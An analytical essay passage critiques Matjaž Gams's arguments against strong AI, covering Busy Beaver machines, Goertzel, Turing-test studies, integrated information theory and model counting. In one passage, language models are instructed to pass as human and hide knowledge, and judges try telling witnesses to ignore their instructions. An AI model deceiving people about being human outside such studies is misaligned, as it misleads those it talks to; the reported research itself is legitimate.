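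People have found six-state machines that they cannot decide. One of them, Antihydra, in effect generates a sequence of numbers that starts at 8. If a number x is even, the next is 3x/2, and if it is odd, the next is (3x − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. The machine halts if and only if, at some point, the sequence has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Blanchard and colleagues report a probabilistic estimate of about 4.84 × 10⁻²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵ for the chance that this ever happens, but nobody has proved that it never does. Echoing Brady, they jokingly predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

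On 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed 608 undecided machines, counting equivalent ones once, and Antihydra remained unsolved. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter *TMBR* (2026) reports that the number of six-state machines solved rose noticeably in September 2026, largely because of AI solvers.

Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied an AI system to the undecided machines in *At the Limits of Computability* (2026). For eleven machines that nobody had publicly analysed, the system found arithmetic rules that describe exactly what each one does, and it proved the rules correct in Lean, another proof checker. Nobody yet knows whether the eleven machines halt. These cases provide no evidence that humans have an insight into halting that computers lack.

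Blanchard and colleagues mention a larger machine, with 748 states, that halts only if ZF contains a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs for ever, but by Gödel's theorem nobody can prove this using ZF alone. A stronger set of axioms would provide a proof, but one would then have to trust those axioms. Anyone who can solve the halting problem must be able to say whether this machine halts, and therefore whether ZF is consistent. In a footnote to his 1995 paper, Gams reported the view that no human or machine can prove that ZF is consistent.

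### Goertzel's argument for strong AI

Gams's argument fails, but this does not prove that people are no stronger than Turing machines. In his review, Marciszewski sets out a direct argument for strong AI by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who contributed to the 1997 book. Goertzel argues that humans are intelligent systems governed by the equations of physics. Turing-machine programs can approximate those equations to any degree of accuracy by dividing space and time into small steps, so they can also simulate intelligent behaviour to any degree of accuracy.

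Gams can't easily resist this argument because he assumes, unlike Penrose, that brain tissue is ordinary matter. If it is, a program that simulates every neuron and connection will also reproduce the interaction between thinking processes that he says gives humans their advantage. He could reply that the simulation would be hopelessly slow, or that nobody could find the right program, but neither reply would show that people can do something a Turing machine can't do in principle.

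Marciszewski doubted the physical premises. He asked whether physics is enough to explain a system made of both software and hardware, as people might be. This doubt is weak, since a running program is a physical process, and a complete simulation of a computer's circuits would reproduce the program's output. He also compared the brain to the weather, in which tiny initial differences lead to very different results. That might make it impossible to predict what a particular person will think next week. But Goertzel's argument requires only intelligent behaviour, and a weather model can produce realistic storms even if it gets their dates wrong.

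Marciszewski's better question was which level of physics the equations describe. He was not sure that nature behaves like a Turing machine at the quantum level, and he noted that the physicists David Bohm and Louis de Broglie expected ever deeper levels with new laws. Goertzel's argument does depend on a Turing machine being able to approximate the relevant laws, including any still undiscovered. Marciszewski recommended "prudent reserve", which is reasonable, but uncertainty about the laws is not evidence that the brain does anything uncomputable.

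Copeland denies that a Turing machine can approximate every continuous system. He points out that the theorem sometimes cited as showing that it can, by Marian Pour-El, covers only one idealised type of analogue computer. As a counterexample, he imagines a device that compares two electric charges and prints 1 if they are exactly equal and 0 if they are not. No fixed number of digits is always enough for a Turing machine to do the same, because the two values may first differ at a later digit. The device would need unlimited precision, and Copeland offers it only as an illustration of what is possible in principle.

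Copeland's reading of the Church-Turing thesis also gives Gams only limited help. Gams called the thesis the essential foundation of strong AI, but on this reading Goertzel cannot use it to support his premise about physics. Copeland thinks the brain could conceivably exceed a Turing machine, but he does not show that it does, which Gams's argument would require.

### Marciszewski's criticisms of Gams

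Marciszewski also thought that Gams exaggerated the significance of these results for science. In his account of the years from 1995, Gams wrote of "bold new ideas" that challenged the fundamentals of computer science and of science in general, naming the Turing machine, Gödel's theorem and Church's thesis. Marciszewski replied that those ideas date from 1931 to 1936, before computer science existed. They challenged David Hilbert's programme for the foundations of mathematics, and Hilbert himself made good use of Gödel's results in a 1939 book.

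The complaint about dates may rest on a misreading. Gams's sentence can also mean that the Turing machine, Gödel's theorem and Church's thesis are the fundamentals being challenged, and elsewhere in the 1995 paper he lists them among the things weak AI disputes. The charge of exaggeration is fair on either reading, because Penrose relies on Gödel's theorem rather than disputing it, and the theorem would still hold if brains could do more than Turing machines.

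Marciszewski's last criticism concerns the Fifth Generation project. Gams connected its disappointing results with doubts about whether logic suits intelligent systems at all. The project used a logic that people had developed over history, but Marciszewski cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that the nervous system must use a logic with a different structure. Marciszewski points out that failure with the human-made logic does not rule out success with the brain's own. Gams had partly allowed for this in a 1995 footnote that exempts fuzzy and many-valued logic from his criticism. Marciszewski suggests that if biologists ever discovered the brain's logic, logicians could test Gams's claim about people definitively by comparing that logic's power with a Turing machine's.

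## What the Turing test and the progress of computers show

Gams also argues, without relying on a theorem, that speed cannot be what computers lack, because they became vastly faster over several decades without becoming intelligent. In his web summary, he calls this the empirical argument and credits it to Dreyfus, Searle and the British computing pioneer Maurice Wilkes, among others. Wilkes wrote in 1992 that all computer systems were still totally unintelligent and that digital computers might be incapable of intelligence. Gams himself argues that computers double their performance every two years, so if they had been even slightly intelligent ten years ago, everyone should be able to notice it by now.

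This assumes that intelligence grows with speed. Five doublings make a computer 32 times faster, but a program that gives foolish answers will still give the same answers, only 32 times sooner. The argument works against the view that faster hardware is enough, which is how Gams sometimes sums up strong AI. It does not refute strong AI as he defines it more exactly, the view that running the right algorithm is enough, because perhaps nobody had yet written that algorithm.

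Gams quantified the argument in 2013, writing that computers had improved by a factor of 100,000 in 20 years, yet judges still needed as many questions to tell computers from people as they had two decades before. He cites no measurements for either claim. Doubling every two years would give a factor of only about 1,000 over that period, although the argument would work just as well with that figure.

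Gams's claim about judges matters more. In his Slovene article of the year before, *Alan M. Turing, izumitelj univerzalnega stroja*, he wrote that unmasking a computer took as long on average as in Turing's day. There can be no average from Turing's day, because he died in 1954, before there were any programs to unmask. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) write in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* that the first well-known conversational program was ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist in 1966, and that no chatbot took part in a Turing-like test until 1972.

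### CYC and the Fifth Generation project

In 1995 Gams had relied on the disappointing results of CYC and the Fifth Generation project. Lenat started CYC in 1984 as a ten-year project funded by a consortium of American companies. AI programs of the time worked only on narrow, carefully chosen tasks. Lenat expected that a large enough store of common sense would let a program answer any sensible question, including those its builders had not foreseen. In 1989 he predicted that machines would begin to learn by themselves once CYC became operational around 1994. Gams wrote in 1995 that nothing like that would happen, and complained that the project had changed its aims and criteria for success several times.

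The Fifth Generation project involved around 100 scientists and produced tens of working computer systems. Gams grants that these did better than commercial systems on specific tasks, but they failed commercially because ordinary personal computers and workstations had more uses and improved faster. This is an awkward example for someone who thinks intelligence requires a different kind of machine, since the specially designed machines lost to conventional ones.

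Gams blamed both failures on a one-sided approach. That diagnosis is reasonable, but it means the failures provide little evidence about programs that learn from examples, because both projects tried to capture intelligence in explicit logical statements.

Discussing such programs in 2013, Gams recalled that Turing had proposed three ways to build an intelligent machine: programming it, letting it learn from scratch, and combining several methods. Gams wrote that machine learning had become one of the most successful parts of AI, but that its products "clearly lack human properties". He thought combining several methods was the most promising approach.

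### Gams's view of the Turing test

Gams needed a way to tell that computers were still unintelligent, and in 1995 he called the Turing test the most interesting scientific test so far. He quoted Turing's forecast that in about 50 years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the computer after five minutes of questions. He answered critics who found typed conversation too narrow by arguing that it can cover many subjects and that IQ tests also work in writing.

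Gams did not think that passing the Turing test would be enough to show that a computer is intelligent. He argued that a chess program can beat most people without being intelligent, while some animals that cannot play chess show signs of intelligence. He valued the test mainly because it exposes differences between people and computers.

He took two of these differences from Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war and later became an AI researcher. Michie called one of them "subarticulacy", people's inability to explain how they do many things. A person can recognise a friend's face but cannot write down the rules for doing it, so a programmer has no rules to put into the computer. The other, "superarticulacy", is a computer's ability to explain too much. Anyone can trace how a program reached its decision, and a suitably written program can report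 its own steps in a way that a person could not. A computer that imitates people therefore has to hide this ability.

Gams thought that superarticulacy also counted against neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths, or weights, change during learning. Even if such a network performed as well as a brain, people could read out its weights, which they cannot do with a brain. This difference is real, but a judge in a Turing test never sees the weights, and a list of weights does not explain how the network reached an answer.

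### Translation, CAPTCHAs and the Chinese room

In 2012 Gams also disagreed with Searle's Chinese room argument. In his retelling, the man in the room translates an English text into Chinese instead of answering questions. Gams rejected the argument's assumption that the room performs perfectly, because he held that real translation requires understanding. He pointed to Google's translations, which were already useful but not of really high quality, and attributed their faults to the program's lack of understanding.

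One faulty program cannot prove that every program without understanding would translate badly. Searle could also answer that he was asking what would follow if the room performed perfectly, not predicting that anyone could build it. But the objection is important for Gams's own position, because if good translation requires understanding, then a computer that translates well must understand, whatever its design. Gams did not say how good a translation must be to count as "really high quality".

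His other example was the CAPTCHA, a test that asks website visitors to read distorted characters. Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* that people often call it a "reverse Turing test" because the judge is a machine. Gams wrote that people pass it easily and computers cannot pass it at all. According to a one-line summary on the news aggregator FeedBagel's page *AI systems achieve 50% pass rate in standard three-party Turing test*, AI models that process images can now solve the traditional picture-recognition versions. Even in 2012, however, a CAPTCHA was weak evidence about understanding, because reading a distorted letter does not require understanding a sentence.

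### Turing tests with large language models

Large language models learn to produce text from statistical patterns in an enormous amount of writing. This gets around subarticulacy because nobody has to write down the rules of conversation. In Jones and Bergen (2024), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, judges talked for five minutes to either a person or a program. They judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and people 67%.

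Turing's best-known version is harder because the judge talks to a person and a computer at once and must choose between them. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this version with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays participants in research. Participants took turns as the judge and as the human competitor, and each game lasted up to five minutes. Some models received only background information and a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

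Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. They then ran 396 games of 15 minutes each with new participants, using GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Dolan (2026) reports the results of the longer games in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. The table shows how often judges chose the program as the human.

| Program | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
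| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

A judge who guesses at random would choose the program half the time. Under the forecast Gams quoted, a program needs to win only 30% of five-minute games, and GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both won at least that share even without a persona. His claim that judges need as many questions as they did 20 years earlier is no longer true. In the longer games, conversations typically had 22 messages, and judges still did no better than chance against GPT-5.

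ELIZA's results support part of the empirical argument. Nearly 60 years of faster hardware had not made the program convincing, so it lacked more than speed. But GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also run on ordinary digital computers. They differ from ELIZA in their programs, as a supporter of strong AI would expect.

The persona is also relevant to Michie's idea of superarticulacy. Judges were most often right when they based their verdict on how directly a witness handled questions or on what the witness didn't know. One judge correctly identified the person because they "didn't know something that any AI should know". A model therefore has to pretend not to know some things, much as Michie expected, and GPT-4.5 did this well enough once it was told what kind of person to imitate. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able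 to work out for themselves how to do so.

Temtsin and colleagues object that studies of this kind depart from Turing's instructions. They published before the three-party results, so they were criticizing earlier studies, including the one with GPT-4. They point out that Turing set no time limit and that his five-minute figure was only a forecast. They add that he described a standard for comparison, a game in which a man pretends to be a woman and the judge must tell him from a real woman. On their reading, a computer passes if judges identify it no more often than they identify the man.

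Both games ran without a time limit, 37 times each. GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed, since judges identified it as the computer in 36 games (97%), while they identified the man in 16 (43%). On average, they spent about 14 minutes on the computer and 24 on the man.

This result does not undermine the later ones. Temtsin and colleagues tested an older model and told it to write formally while making frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd way to imitate a student. They found that a game's length did not significantly affect whether the judge was right. They also concluded that a 50% success rate could replace the game with the man and woman, with a reasonable time limit then being 14 to 23 minutes. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games meet both conditions, and GPT-5 and LLaMa passed.

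A better objection is that the judges did little to test understanding. In the five-minute games, 61% of conversations included small talk, and only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Experts who used such methods systematically might do better, although Turing said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines.

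Gams can consistently say that these models passed without being intelligent, since he never thought that passing was enough. But if he says this, he can no longer use the test as evidence that computers lack understanding. Computers have also shown what they can do outside conversation. The AI system that found and proved rules for undecided Busy Beaver machines was doing original mathematics.

### From intelligence to consciousness

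In *The State of the Integrated Information Theory* (2019), Gams and Tine Kolenik, a colleague at the Jožef Stefan Institute, ask whether AI could be conscious. They use a theory by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi that ties consciousness to the way a system's parts cause one another's states. To calculate the theory's measure, Φ (phi), one measures how much information a system has about its own possible past and future states, then divides the system into parts and measures again. The more information the division destroys, the higher Φ is.

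Nobody can calculate Φ for a large system. Kolenik and Gams timed a program that calculates it, and it took about eight seconds for a system of three elements and about 24 hours for one of seven. They therefore considered whether AI based on explicit rules, such as CYC, and AI based on neural networks meet the theory's five general requirements.

| Requirement | Rules | Neural network | Both together |
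|---|---|---|---|
| The system affects its own states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It has parts that affect the whole | Yes | No | Yes |
| Its possible states differ in their causes and effects | Yes | No | Yes |
| The whole is more than the sum of its parts | No | Yes | Yes |
| No smaller part is as integrated as the whole | No | No | No |

Kolenik and Gams conclude that AI is not yet "Phi-conscious", but that combining the two kinds of AI brings it closer, as the principle of multiple knowledge predicts. Their method guarantees the second conclusion, because they count the combination as meeting a requirement whenever either kind meets it alone. The combination can therefore never do worse than either kind. That rule does not suit the fourth requirement, which is about the system as a whole, because a neural network connected to a separate set of rules might be easy to divide without losing much.

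Kolenik and Gams also disagree with Tononi about which level of a computer to examine. Tononi looks at the transistors, which he thinks are too loosely integrated, and concludes that a computer could behave exactly like a person although "there would literally be nobody there". Kolenik and Gams reply that Φ may be much higher at the level of the algorithm. Their reply fits badly with weak AI, because it suggests that the right algorithm might be enough, whereas Tononi's argument gives Gams a reason to think that computers must be built differently.

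Gams returned to the subject with Sebastjan Kramar in *Evaluating ChatGPT's consciousness and its capability to pass the Turing test* (2024). Mono writes in *Passing the Turing Test, Failing Consciousness* that Gams and Kramar mainly compare ChatGPT with the five axioms of Tononi's theory and survey versions of the Turing test. Mono cites them as concluding that ChatGPT falls far short of the theory's criteria.

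In his own 2025 paper, Mono extends this approach to GPT-4.5 and adds global workspace theory, according to which a mental content becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. He concludes that GPT-4.5 has no experiences and that today's models show "intelligence can be uncoupled from consciousness". He uses the Chinese room to argue that these models lack understanding, whereas Gams rejected the thought experiment's central assumption in 2012.

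In 1995 Gams had already listed consciousness among the properties that an intelligent system would need, along with others such as autonomy and adaptability. The later papers made it central, which changes what could count as evidence. Better conversation or mathematics would be evidence that a computer is intelligent, but on Tononi's theory no behaviour can prove that it is conscious. If Gams's claim is now that computers are not conscious, the progress of AI cannot refute it, and the old observation that fast computers behaved unintelligently cannot support it.

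### Whether a language model is one model or many

Gams's 1995 condition for refuting weak AI is a single-model system "capable of true intelligent behaviour", so it still concerns behaviour. Applying it to LLaMa-3.1-405B requires deciding whether that program is a single model. Gams's writings suggest at least three ways to count models, which give different answers.

In 1995 Gams counted models by the viewpoints they represent, and estimated that over 99% of existing computer systems used only one model. A language model can argue either side of a question and imitate many kinds of people, so it may contain many viewpoints. But the same weights produce them all, so it has no obvious subsystem for each.

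The year before, he had counted even naive Bayes as multiple, with one knowledge base for each attribute. By that standard, a language model with billions of weights is surely multiple too, and so is almost any program that weighs several pieces of evidence. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 99%.

The 2019 paper treats a neural network as one kind of AI that needs to be combined with another system. It describes the network as a unified system that can't be reduced to the sum of its parts. By that description, a language model is a single model, so Gams's thesis is false if the model's behaviour is truly intelligent.

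A team of AI agents raises the same problem. Suppose several copies of one language model work together, with one proposing solutions and another looking for mistakes. They have different tasks and correct each other, as Gams recommends, but they all use the same weights. Counting interacting processes gives many models, while counting sets of trained weights gives only one. A single computer can also run all the copies in turn.

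The thesis needs a rule for counting models that is set before anyone looks at the results. One possible rule would count two parts as separate models only if they were trained or written separately and each can answer the question alone. GINESYS would then be two models, while naive Bayes and LLaMa would each be one. Gams could reject this rule, but he would need to offer another that does not count every successful program as multiple. He would also have to define "true intelligent behaviour", since he does not accept passing the Turing test as proof of it.

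Gams's 2013 position rules out human-level intelligence on present computers. It is easier to test, because an ordinary computer with such intelligence would refute it, no matter how many models its program contained.
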